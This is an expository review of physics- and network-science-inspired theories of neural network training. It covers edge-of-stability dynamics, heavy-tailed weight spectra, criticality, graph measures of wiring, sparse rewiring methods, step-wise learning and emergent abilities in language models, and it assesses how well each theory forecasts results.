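Stability theory gives different thresholds for gradient descent with *momentum*, which carries part of each step over into the next. At a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold is 200 without momentum, but with a momentum setting of 0.9 it is 380 for Polyak's version and 136 for Nesterov's. Cohen and colleagues trained networks with both versions at several settings, and each time the sharpness rose to the calculated threshold and levelled off. The thresholds were calculated without fitting a constant to the plateaus, so the plateau heights count as forecasts. Experiments, rather than the theory, showed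 that the sharpness levels off. Stanisław Jastrzębski and colleagues had conjectured the general pattern in 2020 from small-batch training, but they ran no full-batch experiments.

Staying below the threshold throughout training is possible but very slow. In one image network, the sharpness would rise from about 6 to 2,228 if the learning rate were tiny. To stay stable, the rate would have to be below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,600 steps. The same network finished training in 329 steps at a rate of 0.16.

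### Why training does not blow up

On a quadratic loss, crossing the threshold would make training diverge. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why this doesn't happen in neural networks. The loss is like a valley whose walls get steeper further along. Let x be the distance from the valley floor and v the position along the valley. The walls then contribute ½S(v)x² to the loss. The slope of this term in the direction of v is ½S′(v)x², which has the same sign on both walls. Bouncing between the walls therefore pushes the network back towards the wider part of the valley, and the push grows with the square of the bounce's size.

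Let y be the sharpness minus 2/η. Damian and colleagues derived approximately

x(next) = −(1 + ηy) x

y(next) = y + η (a − b x²/2)

where a measures how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and b is the squared length of the gradient of the sharpness. When y is positive, the bounces grow. Once x² exceeds 2a/b, the sharpness falls. It drops below the threshold, the bounces die down, and the sharpness begins to rise again. After a change of variables, these are the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for populations of predators and prey.

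This explains the plateau after the fact, although the equations also gave the detailed course of the loss and the sharpness, which matched experiments. The derivation assumes progressive sharpening and allows for only one unstable direction. Networks usually have several at once, and the bounces along them interact, often chaotically.

### Computing the path of training

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoided this difficulty by calculating the average path and ignoring the individual bounces. For one unstable direction, their *central flow* is

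dw/dt = −η [ gradient of the loss + ½σ² × gradient of the sharpness ]

where w stands for the averaged weights and σ² for the average squared size of the bounces. They chose σ² so that the sharpness stays exactly at 2/η. This gives σ² = 2a/b, the level at which rising and falling balance in the earlier equations. The general version covers any number of unstable directions. The ceiling of 2/η came from observation, and the rest of the derivation was informal, so the case for the flow depends on how well it matches real training.

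They started the flow and real training from the same weights in six kinds of network, including an image transformer and a small sequence model of the Mamba type, and the two paths generally stayed close. The flow also reproduced the smoothed loss curves and the size of the bounces. The usual approximation, which ignores the bounces, drifted away from real training once the sharpness reached 2/η. The flow's results count as very detailed forecasts because they fitted no constant to the paths.

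The match got worse at high learning rates, after very large spikes in the gradient, and in networks with ReLU units, whose response has a kink. It was also worse for cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, than for squared error. Such a forecast also saves an engineer no time, because computing the flow requires repeated estimates of the sharpest directions and of how their curvature changes. This takes so much computation that the tests used only small networks and datasets.

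The flow is more useful for explaining what training algorithms do. Cohen, Damian and colleagues derived one for RMSProp, then switched off the part that steers towards lower curvature. The altered flow entered regions of higher curvature, where its steps were smaller, and the loss fell more slowly. A good algorithm of this type therefore both adapts to curvature and keeps it low.

Later work removed some of the restrictions. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, derived central flows for momentum, Adam and AdamW (a version of Adam with weight decay). *Edge Flow* (2026) proposes an alternative model that also reproduces the loss spikes and the oscillation of the sharpness, which a central flow averages out.

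The rise in sharpness is less well understood than the plateau. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) points out that the earlier explanations apply near the threshold and do not show why training reaches it from an arbitrary start. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), sharpness rises only if it starts below the level at which it would stabilise and the effective learning rate leaves room for a rise. Simon and colleagues report proofs of progressive sharpening for deep networks without nonlinear functions, but no quantitative explanation for realistic networks.

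### Small batches and language models

In ordinary training on small batches, each step follows a slightly different loss. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) notes that the sharpness of the full loss need not settle near 2/η, which Cohen and colleagues had observed in 2021. The level at which sharpness plateaus also depends on the algorithm, so a test on language models needs a broader definition of the edge.

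Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) supplied a test for the edge of stability in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*. They paused training, replaced the loss around the current weights with a quadratic approximation, and added a correction for directions in which the loss curves downwards. Then they simulated further training on this simplified loss at learning rates near the real one. If the simulation is stable at rates slightly below the real one and diverges at rates slightly above it, the model is at the edge.

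They applied this test more than 3,000 times, in over 100 training runs of language models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. Many of the models were at the edge for much of training, but they left it after a large enough cut in the learning rate and did not reach it when the batches were too small. When the peak learning rate was as high as 0.04, the simulation became unstable at about a tenth of the rate in use, and the final loss was worse than at lower peak rates. An engineer could use this ratio as a warning that the rate is too high, but could probably learn the same thing from a few short runs at different rates.

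The edge of stability is self-organisation in the broad sense, because training brings the sharpness to a definite value by itself. But the engineer sets that value by choosing η, and the threshold is a limit on step size, not a continuous phase transition with correlations across the whole network. Complexity researchers had not predicted the plateau in sharpness. The central ideas came from optimisation researchers, who borrowed the method of averaging from dynamical systems theory.

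### Heavy-tailed weight matrices

In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Martin and Mahoney made the bolder claim that a network's final weights show how well it was trained. They called their theory *heavy-tailed self-regularisation* because training seems to restrain the weights as an explicit penalty would.

The measurement starts with the weights of one layer, arranged in a matrix W with N rows and M columns. From these one computes the M eigenvalues λ of WᵀW/N, each of which measures how strongly the layer amplifies signals in one direction. If the weights are independent random numbers with variance 1 and the matrix is large, random matrix theory confines the eigenvalues to a fixed band. When N is four times M, the band runs from 0.25 to 2.25. Training pushes some eigenvalues far above it. In a *heavy-tailed* spectrum, their density falls off slowly, as a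 power law:

density of eigenvalues at λ ∝ λ^(−α)

To estimate α, one chooses a cut-off λ_min and uses the k eigenvalues above it:

α = 1 + k / (sum of ln(λ/λ_min) over these k eigenvalues)

A smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 2, a tenth of the eigenvalues above the cut-off are more than ten times the cut-off, but if α is 4, only a thousandth are. Martin's free software WeightWatcher estimates α for every layer without training or test data.

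*Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models* (2019) sorts the spectra of weight matrices into six types, ranging from random-like through heavy-tailed to collapsed. It reports training a small image network at batch sizes from 500 down to 2. At smaller batch sizes, the spectra changed gradually from random-like to heavy-tailed, and test accuracy improved. The paper speculates that all large, well-optimised networks have heavy-tailed spectra. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) reports fits to nearly 10,000 matrices from more than 50 pretrained architectures. The fitted exponent was between 2 and 4 for 70–80% of the matrices and below 2 for another 10–20%.

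### Can the exponent replace a test set?

Martin, Peng and Mahoney compared several such measures on hundreds of public models in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (*Nature Communications*, 2021). Measures of the overall size of the weights correlated well with published accuracies among well-trained models, but often failed to separate good models from bad ones. Measures based on α did better at both tasks. For example, the original GPT had many layers with unusually large exponents, while its improved successor GPT-2 had fewer.

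The models' accuracies were already published, so these correlations are not forecasts. Within a family such as ResNet, deeper versions are usually more accurate. Any quantity that changes steadily with depth will therefore correlate with accuracy, and counting layers is a strong baseline.

A harder test came from a 2020 NeurIPS contest in which entrants had to predict which of many networks, differing in depth and training settings, would generalise best. Martin and Mahoney analysed these networks in 2021 and found a case of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a trend across a whole group disappears or reverses within its subgroups. Measures of weight size did well across all the networks together but could fail among networks of equal depth. The exponent α tracked quality among networks of equal depth but could show the opposite trend when depths were mixed, so an engineer comparing models of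 different depths cannot simply choose the one with the smallest α. Martin and Mahoney's preferred measure combines shape with size by multiplying α by the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue.

Yaoqing Yang and colleagues, including Martin and Mahoney, later compared 28 measures on hundreds of transformers they had trained and 51 public language models. Measures of heavy tails correlated with performance better than the more popular alternatives. In a more independent study in 2022, the physicists Matthias Thamm, Max Staats and Bernd Rosenow found that most of the spectrum of a trained network looks random and that only the largest values seem to carry learned information. They also concluded that the tail is not, in general, a power law.

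Their conclusion is plausible because the fits cover a short range. If α is 3 and 100 eigenvalues lie above the cut-off, the largest will typically be only about ten times the cut-off. Over that range, several other curves look much like a power law. Even if the power law is exact, the statistical error in α is about 0.2.

A smaller α is not always better, either. In 2025 Hari Prakash and Martin trained a small network on 1,000 handwritten digits for ten million steps. Its test accuracy eventually collapsed while its training accuracy stayed perfect. By then α had fallen below 2, which they interpret as a sign of overfitting. But an α below 2 may not be a reliable sign, because more than a tenth of the matrices in the 2019 survey also had exponents below 2, and they came from widely used models.

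The exponent can also change while the network's behaviour stays the same. Multiplying all the weights into a ReLU unit by 10 and dividing all the weights out of it by 10 leaves every output of the network unchanged. Doing this with a different factor for each unit can give even a random matrix a heavy tail. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) bases its critique on this kind of missing invariance. Ordinary training may seldom produce such distortions, so α could still correlate with quality in practice. The cause of the correlation is still under study, and *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026) proposes to explain it.

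### Pruning and layer-wise settings

The exponent has been more useful for comparing layers within one model. *Pruning* removes weights so that a network is smaller and takes less compute to run. In 2024 Haiquan Lu and colleagues, including Mahoney, introduced AlphaPruning, which removes fewer weights from layers with heavier tails, on the theory that these layers have learned more. They removed 80% of the weights of LLaMA-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, and this damaged the model less than removing the same share from every layer.

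Related methods adjust training. TempBalance (2023) gives a higher learning rate to layers with lighter tails, and AlphaDecay (2025) gives them stronger weight decay. *Heavy-Tailed Regularization of Weight Matrices in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) adds a term based on the exponent α to the training loss of image classifiers. In 2025 Yuanzhe Hu and colleagues showed that α depends partly on whether a matrix is long and narrow or nearly square. Measuring it on submatrices of a fixed shape removed this bias and improved AlphaPruning.

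These methods give engineers practical guidance, and their developers compared them with uniform settings, the right baseline. But the methods need only a rough ranking of the layers, so they would work just as well if the tails were not power laws and had nothing to do with physics.

### Do networks organise themselves to criticality?

Avalanche sizes in Bak's sandpile follow a power law, so some researchers treat power laws in trained networks as signs of self-organised criticality. *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025), for instance, reports that connection weights gradually approach a power-law distribution late in training, and links this to a phase transition in the network's connectivity.

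But power laws also arise without criticality. Suppose noise multiplies a weight by either 1.5 or 0.5 at each step, with equal probability, and then adds a small random number. The weight usually shrinks, but an occasional run of 1.5s makes it very large. In the long run, the probability that it exceeds a large value x is proportional to 1/x. Other multipliers give other exponents, so no parameter needs a special value. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) shows that training on small batches can produce heavy-tailed weights in this way. According to the paper, heavy-tailed spectra could come from such weights, from strong correlations within the matrix, or from both. Multiplicative noise could therefore explain the effect of batch size that Martin and Mahoney observed, without any critical point.

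A better test checks several exponents against one another. Near a critical point, the sizes and durations of avalanches both follow power laws, and the average size grows as a power of the duration. Theory requires

growth exponent = (duration exponent − 1) / (size exponent − 1)

*Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (2025) confirms this relation for avalanches of activity in networks with random Gaussian weights, and criticises earlier work for relying on indirect signs of criticality. The relation is more than a description, because measurements could have contradicted it. But satisfying it is not conclusive evidence of criticality, since Jonathan Touboul and Alain Destexhe showed in 2017 that some systems without a critical point satisfy it too. The networks were also untrained, so the result does not show whether training leads to criticality.

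If training is self-organised in Bak's sense, it should move networks towards the critical point from either side. The direct tests so far count against this prediction. In *Towards Critical Branching Mechanism in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), the smallest network produced power-law avalanches when it performed best, but the exponent changed substantially with the threshold for counting a unit as active. Larger networks stayed on the quiet side of the transition throughout training.

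Vock and Meisel (2026), in *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks*, trained networks with nine hidden layers on MNIST and measured how fast small differences between inputs grew from layer to layer. Ordinary gradient descent moved the networks away from the critical point and into the chaotic phase, which is the opposite of the direction the hypothesis requires.

Vock and Meisel could bring a network to criticality by adding a rule of their own. The rule weakens some of a unit's incoming connections if its output varies a lot between images, and strengthens them if its output varies little. Without any training on the task, it brought networks from both sides of the transition to the critical point. This is less surprising than it may seem, because the target for each unit was the average variation of the images themselves, so the rule directly favours signals that neither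 grow nor fade. When they combined the rule with gradient descent, a strong enough version kept the networks near criticality, but accuracy fell as the rule got stronger and was highest with gradient descent alone. They suggest that a rule better aligned with the task might avoid this loss of accuracy.

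## Network science: does the wiring diagram predict performance?

Weight-spectrum methods estimate a network's quality from the values of its weights. Network scientists have instead tried to predict performance from the wiring, meaning which parts of the network are connected.

### Turning a neural network into a graph

In network science, a *graph* is a set of nodes joined by links. A node's *degree* is its number of links, and a *hub* is a node with an unusually high degree. The *path length* L is the number of links on the shortest route between two nodes, averaged over all pairs. The *clustering coefficient* C is the share of pairs of a node's neighbours that are linked, averaged over all nodes. A *community* is a group of nodes with many links inside the group and few to the rest of the graph.

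In a ring of 64 nodes, each linked to its four nearest neighbors on each side, the clustering coefficient C is 0.64 and the average path length L is 4.4. If the same number of links are placed at random, C drops to about 0.13 and L to about 2.2. In 1998 Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz showed that randomly rewiring only a few links in such a ring makes the paths much shorter but preserves most of the clustering. Graphs with both short paths and high clustering are called *small worlds*. Two other models are also standard. The Erdős–Rényi model links every pair of nodes with the same probability. The Barabási–Albert model adds nodes one at a time, and each new node is more likely to be linked to nodes that already have many links, so hubs form.

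These measures are of little use for an ordinary neural network. In a fully connected network, each unit is linked to every unit in the next layer, so all networks of the same shape have the same wiring. No three units form a triangle, so C is always zero. Researchers must therefore decide what counts as a node, and the main studies made different choices.

### Randomly wired image networks

Xie, Kirillov and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition*, built image classifiers from random graphs. Each node was a convolution, and each link carried data from one convolution to another. They generated 32-node graphs with each of the three models, directed the links so that no loops formed, and combined several graphs into one classifier. Each node adds up its inputs before processing them, so extra links add almost no computation.

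Every network trained successfully. On ImageNet, the accuracy of networks from the same generator usually varied by only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. The best generator, a Watts–Strogatz model that started with a ring of nodes and rewired each link with probability 0.75, averaged 73.8%. A Barabási–Albert model in which each new node adds one link averaged 70.7%, but all three random-graph models had settings that exceeded 73%. Rewiring with probability 0.75 destroys most of the ring's clustering, so the best result is not evidence that small-world structure improves accuracy.

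Larger versions of the best random design reached 79.0%. Two hand-designed networks that need about the same computation, ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-50, reached 77.1% and 78.4%, but the random networks had about a quarter more weights. Among small networks, the random ones averaged 74.7%, while designs found by automated search ranged from 72.5% to 75.7%. Random wiring was competitive, but Xie and colleagues found the best settings by trying them, and no graph measure predicted which would perform best.

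### A favourable range of clustering and path length

*Graph Structure of Neural Networks* (You, Leskovec and colleagues, 2020) looked for such a measure. It divided the units of each layer into 64 groups and used a graph with 64 nodes to set the connections between layers. Group i in one layer sends its output to group j in the next only if nodes i and j share a link. The complete graph, with C and L both equal to 1, gives a fully connected network. Sparser graphs remove weights, so those networks were widened until their computation matched that of the fully connected network to within 0.5%.

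"Graph Structure of Neural Networks" (You et al., 2020) reports results for five-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 3,942 different wiring graphs. The complete graph had an error of 33.3%, and the best graph 32.1%. The good graphs had a clustering coefficient between 0.10 and 0.50 and an average path length between 1.82 and 2.75. The paper also tested about 50 graphs in each of several convolutional networks on ImageNet, where the best graphs beat the complete one by 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points. The favourable ranges of clustering and path length overlapped across architectures. Graphs in the range common to all of them had an average error of 32.5% on CIFAR-10, which is a fairer figure to compare with the complete graph's error than the best result from thousands of graphs.

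The favourable range describes the CIFAR-10 results, and its reappearance on ImageNet comes closer to a forecast. But the complete graph is a weak baseline, because the networks compared with it were sparser and wider. The random 64-node graph above, with C of 0.13 and L of 2.2, also falls in the favourable range for CIFAR-10. Sparsity and width may therefore explain part of the gain, regardless of how the nodes are linked.

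The pattern also had exceptions. The trend reversed in three-layer networks, and in an 11-layer network You and colleagues found no favourable range. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the complete graph beat most sparse ones. They suggested that wiring matters less when a task is easy for the network, and sparse graphs did regain their advantage when the researchers narrowed that network. An engineer would still have to find out which case applies, but could do so with a short training run and no graph theory, since errors after three of 100 passes through ImageNet already had a correlation of 0.93 with the final errors.

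Other researchers have used graph measures to choose among candidate architectures. Huang, Pedapati and colleagues (2024), in *Graph is all you need?*, ranked untrained networks by average degree and found the best of 200 in 217 seconds of processor time. Ranking by number of weights, which also requires no training, is a natural baseline for this method.

### Neural capacitance

Suppose an engineer wants to adapt one of 17 existing image classifiers to a new dataset but cannot afford to finish training all of them. For this problem, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Network properties determine neural network performance*, treated every weight as a node. The link between two weights in neighbouring layers has a strength equal to the second derivative of the loss with respect to both, which measures how much a change in one weight alters the gradient for the other. They then computed

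β = Σ (out_i × in_i) / Σ in_i

where in_i and out_i are the total strengths of the links into and out of node i. The formula comes from earlier work on the resilience of networks such as ecosystems. Jiang and colleagues called β the *neural capacitance* and proved that it reaches zero when training converges. To predict a model's final accuracy, they recorded β and the accuracy on held-out images during the first few *epochs*, or passes through the data. They fitted a straight line to these points and read off the accuracy at β = 0.

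The table shows how well several methods ranked the 17 models. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relation to the true ranking. The simplest baseline ranks models by their best accuracy so far. NCE is a score that requires no training on the new data.

| Dataset | Neural capacitance, 5 epochs | Best accuracy so far, 5 epochs | Best accuracy so far, 10 epochs | NCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
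| CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| SVHN | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.60 | −0.03 |
| Birds | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.05 |

On every dataset, capacitance with five epochs of data beat this baseline and several more elaborate ways of extrapolating the learning curve, but it lost to NCE on CIFAR-100. The preprint *Neural Capacitance* (Jiang, Pedapati and colleagues, 2022) had compared it only with learning-curve methods and reported a 38% improvement on CIFAR-100.

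Calculating capacitance also adds about 1.3 times as much computation per epoch as training itself, so five epochs with capacitance take about as much computation as 11 or 12 epochs of training alone. Even compared with the best accuracy after ten epochs, capacitance ranked the models better on four of the five datasets. These forecasts are useful, although all the models were image classifiers.

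Computing β for a whole network would take too long, so Jiang and colleagues attached a small block of layers with frozen random weights to each model and computed β for that block. Because the block had the same layers every time, the differences in β must come mainly from the signals and errors passing through it. The results therefore do not show that wiring determines performance, despite the paper's title.

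### Rewiring sparse networks during training

Network science has had more influence on how engineers build sparse networks, which keep only a small share of the possible links. In 2018 Decebal Mocanu and colleagues introduced *sparse evolutionary training*, or SET. It starts with a random sparse network and periodically removes the links with the smallest weights, then adds the same number at random. RigL, a later method, adds links where the gradient is largest.

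Carlo Vittorio Cannistraci's group replaced the random choice with *link prediction*, a technique for guessing which links are missing from a network. The idea is that two nodes are likely to connect if they belong to the same tight community. Units in adjacent layers that have no direct link can still have an indirect route of three links between them. For each such pair, the method considers every node z on these routes:

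score = Σ over z of (1 + links from z inside the community) / (1 + links from z to the outside)

The score depends only on the wiring and requires no gradients. The original method always added the links with the highest scores, and often put back the links it had just removed. Zhang, Cerretti and colleagues (2025), in *Brain network science modelling of sparse neural networks enables Transformers and LLMs*, introduced a version called CHTs that adds randomness by treating the scores as probabilities. With 1% of the links, CHTs reached 70.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 62.9% for the fully connected network, 63.9% for RigL and 62.7% for SET, which adds links at random. The original link-prediction method reached 59.1%.

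They also trained LLaMA-type language models. The table gives *perplexity*, which is e raised to the loss, so lower is better. CHTss is a variant of CHTs that starts with half the links and gradually removes more.

| Parameters | Links kept | Fully connected | SET | CHTs | CHTss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 30% | 26.56 | 31.77 | 28.12 | 27.62 |
| 60 million | 5% | 26.56 | 39.70 | 36.47 | 35.10 |
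| 130 million | 30% | 19.27 | 20.82 | 20.10 | 19.85 |
| 130 million | 5% | 19.27 | 28.37 | 26.45 | 25.07 |
| 1 billion | 30% | 14.62 | 16.37 | 14.53 | 15.41 |

A sparse model beat the fully connected one only at the largest size, and only by 0.006 in loss. This was a single run, and the sparse model's learning rate was 7.5 times as high, so the result is weak evidence that a language model can do without 70% of its links. The sparse models also saved no time, because common hardware does not run faster when the missing links are scattered. Zhang and colleagues did not compare training speeds.

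### Network theory or sparsity alone?

The comparison with SET isolates the effect of the network theory better, because both methods keep the same number of links. But the CHTs figures are the best of eight starting patterns. Even the worst of the eight beat SET at 60 million parameters, but at 130 million it did so only when the model kept 30% of the links. In a short run of the smallest model with 10% of the links, Zhang and colleagues varied only the rule for adding links. Probabilistic link prediction gave lower perplexity than random choice, which suggests that the theory contributes something.

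In translation, gradually removing links mattered more. On a small English–German dataset, the fully connected model scored 31.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. With 5% of the links, CHTs and SET both scored about 29, while CHTss scored 32.0. GraNet, which also removes links gradually but uses gradients to choose new ones, scored 31.3, so most of CHTss's improvement over SET required no link prediction.

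Hubs by themselves do not help either. In *Heterogeneous Connectivity in Sparse Networks*, Tomczak (2026) fixed the wiring of small networks before training and varied how unevenly the links were spread. With 10% of the links, every pattern, including uniform random wiring, came within 0.6 percentage points of the fully connected network on four datasets. Patterns with strong hubs had no advantage. When RigL rewired the networks during training, it produced hubs, and the final unevenness hardly depended on the starting pattern. Starting with that level of unevenness raised accuracy by 0.16 to 0.49 percentage points on three datasets. Tomczak concluded that which units become hubs matters more than how uneven the degrees are, and a degree distribution does not show which units are hubs.

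### Where the paths break

Network science does give a sharp prediction for extremely sparse networks. A link is useful only if a path leads to it from the input and another leads from it to the output. If each unit could receive 512 links and 1% of them remain, units receive about five on average, and only 0.6% receive none. If 0.25% remain, the average is 1.3 and 28% receive none. Any links out of these units are useless, which cuts off further units in the next layers.

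Pasande, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *When Sparsity Breaks Connectivity*, calculated this loss layer by layer with a mean-field approximation:

reached units = width × [1 − (1 − p)^(reached units in the previous layer)]

where p is the share of links that remain. A matching formula works back from the output. For four-layer networks with a common type of random wiring, the calculation put the collapse at about 99.6% to 99.7% sparsity, and simulated random networks agreed.

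They then trained such networks on CIFAR-100 with SET's rewiring rule and with a modified rule that removes useless links first and adds links that complete a path. At 99% sparsity, the two rules gave almost the same accuracy, 24.8% and 24.9%. The modified rule led by 1.5 percentage points at 99.75% sparsity, and at 99.9% it reached 14.7% accuracy, compared with 8.2% for SET's rule. At that sparsity, only 48% of the links in the network trained with SET's rule still lay on a complete path.

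The calculation used no constant fitted to accuracy, and it correctly identified where path-preserving rewiring starts to help, so it counts as a forecast. Few engineers would train a network this sparse, because accuracy had already fallen far by that point. The sparse language models above kept at least 5% of their links, and they use residual connections, which the calculation does not cover.

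### Communities in trained weights

Communities, or groups of strongly connected units, might help people understand a neural network if each one did a separate job. Daniel Filan and colleagues looked for them in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021). They treated units as nodes and weights as links, divided each network into groups, and measured how much weight crossed between the groups. Trained networks usually separated more cleanly than untrained ones, and often more cleanly than copies of themselves with the weights shuffled within each layer. The researchers included the shuffled copies because unevenly sized weights can produce groups by chance.

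The effect was modest. An earlier paper on the same question, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), reports that pruned networks were often more modular than all 320 of their shuffled copies but remained "rather monolithic" in absolute terms.

Even if a network's weights divide cleanly into groups, each group may not have its own function. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) distinguishes modularity in graph theory from modularity in engineering, where a module does an identifiable job. In a follow-up study, Shlomi Hod, Filan and others tested the groups, partly by disabling them. They found that groups based only on weights tended to matter more to performance, and to respond more consistently to features of the input, than random sets of units. This is evidence of some specialisation, but it does not show what a given group does.

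*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) applies the idea of communities to language models, but none of the studies above used a graph measure to forecast the performance of a large transformer. Wiring alone is unlikely to predict performance for the usual dense models, because two transformers of the same shape have identical wiring even if only one is well trained. A measure that distinguishes them must also use their weights or the signals passing through them.

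## Sudden jumps in ability

Two transformers with the same architecture can have different abilities, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. Physicists compare these jumps to phase transitions. The comparison helps with prediction only if researchers can use it to work out in advance when a jump will happen, or at what model size.

### Learning in steps

One theory predicts sudden jumps in *deep linear networks*, which have several layers of weights but no nonlinear functions between them. Such a network can compute only what a single layer could, but its training is more complicated because the weights of different layers multiply one another. Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli solved the training equations in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013).

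They started from the correlations between inputs and desired outputs. Any table of such correlations splits into independent patterns, each with a strength s. In data about living things, the contrast between animals and plants might be a strong pattern, and the contrast between two songbirds a weak one. Let a be the strength of a pattern in the network's own outputs. With one hidden layer,

τ × da/dt = 2a (s − a)

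where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. While a is tiny, it grows very slowly, because its growth is proportional to a itself. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s / [ 1 + (s/a₀ − 1) exp(−2st/τ) ]

The table gives the times for patterns that start at a strength a₀ of one millionth.

| Strength s | Time until half learned | Time to go from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.9 τ | 0.5 τ |
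| 2 | 3.6 τ | 1.1 τ |
| 1 | 6.9 τ | 2.2 τ |

The network learns the strongest pattern first, and for each pattern, the wait before learning visibly begins is much longer than the rise that follows. Smaller initial weights lengthen the wait but not the rise, so the jump looks more sudden. These times are forecasts because they are calculated from the data and the initial weights, with no fitted constant. The derivation assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and that the initial weights already line up with the patterns. Saxe and his coauthors also compared the formula with a network of tanh units, but cautioned that the agreement depends on the problem.

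*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) explains why nonlinear networks can also learn in steps. If two hidden units have the same weights, they receive the same gradient and stay identical, so the network behaves as if it had one unit fewer. The best solution of a narrow network is therefore also a point of zero gradient in a wider one, usually a saddle. Training can slow down near such a saddle, bring one more unit into use, and then slow down again near the next. In a ReLU network, each step adds kinks to the function. In a transformer's attention layer, each step adds an *attention head*, a component that picks out earlier tokens to use.

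The cause of the delay varies with the type of network, however. In linear networks, it comes from differences in the strength of the patterns in the data. In networks whose hidden units respond to products of their weights, including a simplified form of attention, it comes from chance differences between the units' initial weights. Changing the initialisation can also make the same network learn smoothly instead of in steps.

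Researchers can calculate the order of learning for some nonlinear networks. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) studied two-layer networks that learn modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. The networks build their answers from waves of different frequencies, learning those with the largest coefficients first.

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculated the length of the first plateau in deep networks with smooth nonlinear functions. It depends on r, the number of layers that start with weights of a small size ε. If r is 2, the plateau lengthens only as ln(1/ε). If r is 3 or more, it lengthens as 1/ε^(r−2), so making these weights ten times smaller makes the plateau ten times longer for r = 3 and a hundred times longer for r = 4. The other layers change the length only by a constant factor.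 Experiments agreed closely with the theory. But the theory requires some direct correlation between inputs and outputs. For networks with a single output, it also predicts just one departure from the plateau, in which several nonlinear features of the target begin to emerge together.

Training after the first departure is harder to calculate. Establishing that deeper networks learn in steps throughout training is an open problem, according to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025). Simon and colleagues likewise find no unified theory of nonlinear networks, although these networks, too, often learn simpler functions first.

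### Emergent abilities and the scoring dispute

The jumps that drew the most public attention occur between models of different sizes. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if smaller language models lack it and larger ones have it. According to McKenzie, they described emergence as occurring when "quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior", and cited Philip Anderson's 1972 article "More Is Different". Anderson argued that large collections of particles have properties that nobody could find by extrapolating from a few.

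In one example, a model with 6 billion parameters solved 1% of three-digit additions, one with 13 billion solved 8%, and one with 175 billion solved 80%. Wei and colleagues listed 137 such abilities. They used the concept of emergence from physics to describe these abilities, but they did not take from physics a way to calculate the model size at which an ability would appear. Their definition even requires that an emergent ability could not be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models.

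Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the errors are independent, the share of correct answers is the per-token accuracy raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per token | Ten-token answers fully correct |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
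| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

A steady improvement on individual tokens therefore looks like an ability that appears suddenly. On a test of 100 questions, the first model would probably score zero, and its progress would go unnoticed.

If sudden jumps come only from how answers are scored, finer measurements should make them predictable. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) lists several methods that build on this idea. With one of these methods, PassUntil, researchers sample answers until one is correct, so they can measure success rates far too low for an ordinary test to detect. Its developers reported predicting a 2.4-billion-parameter model's code-writing score before training it.

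The choice of score does not explain every jump. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) scored models by the probability they assigned to the correct answer, which can change smoothly. Performance on CommonsenseQA and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, still stayed flat before rising. They add that an all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, since a program that is 95% correct may not run.

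Averages can also hide jumps. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) cites a finding by Zhao and colleagues that models of the same size often either solve a task reliably or fail completely, depending on their random initial weights. Larger models succeed more often, so average performance across many models rises gradually with size. If researchers train only one model of each size, chance partly determines the size at which the jump seems to occur. The paper also studied Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten random starts for each size. Abilities appeared suddenly during training when a model learned the attention patterns that the task needed.

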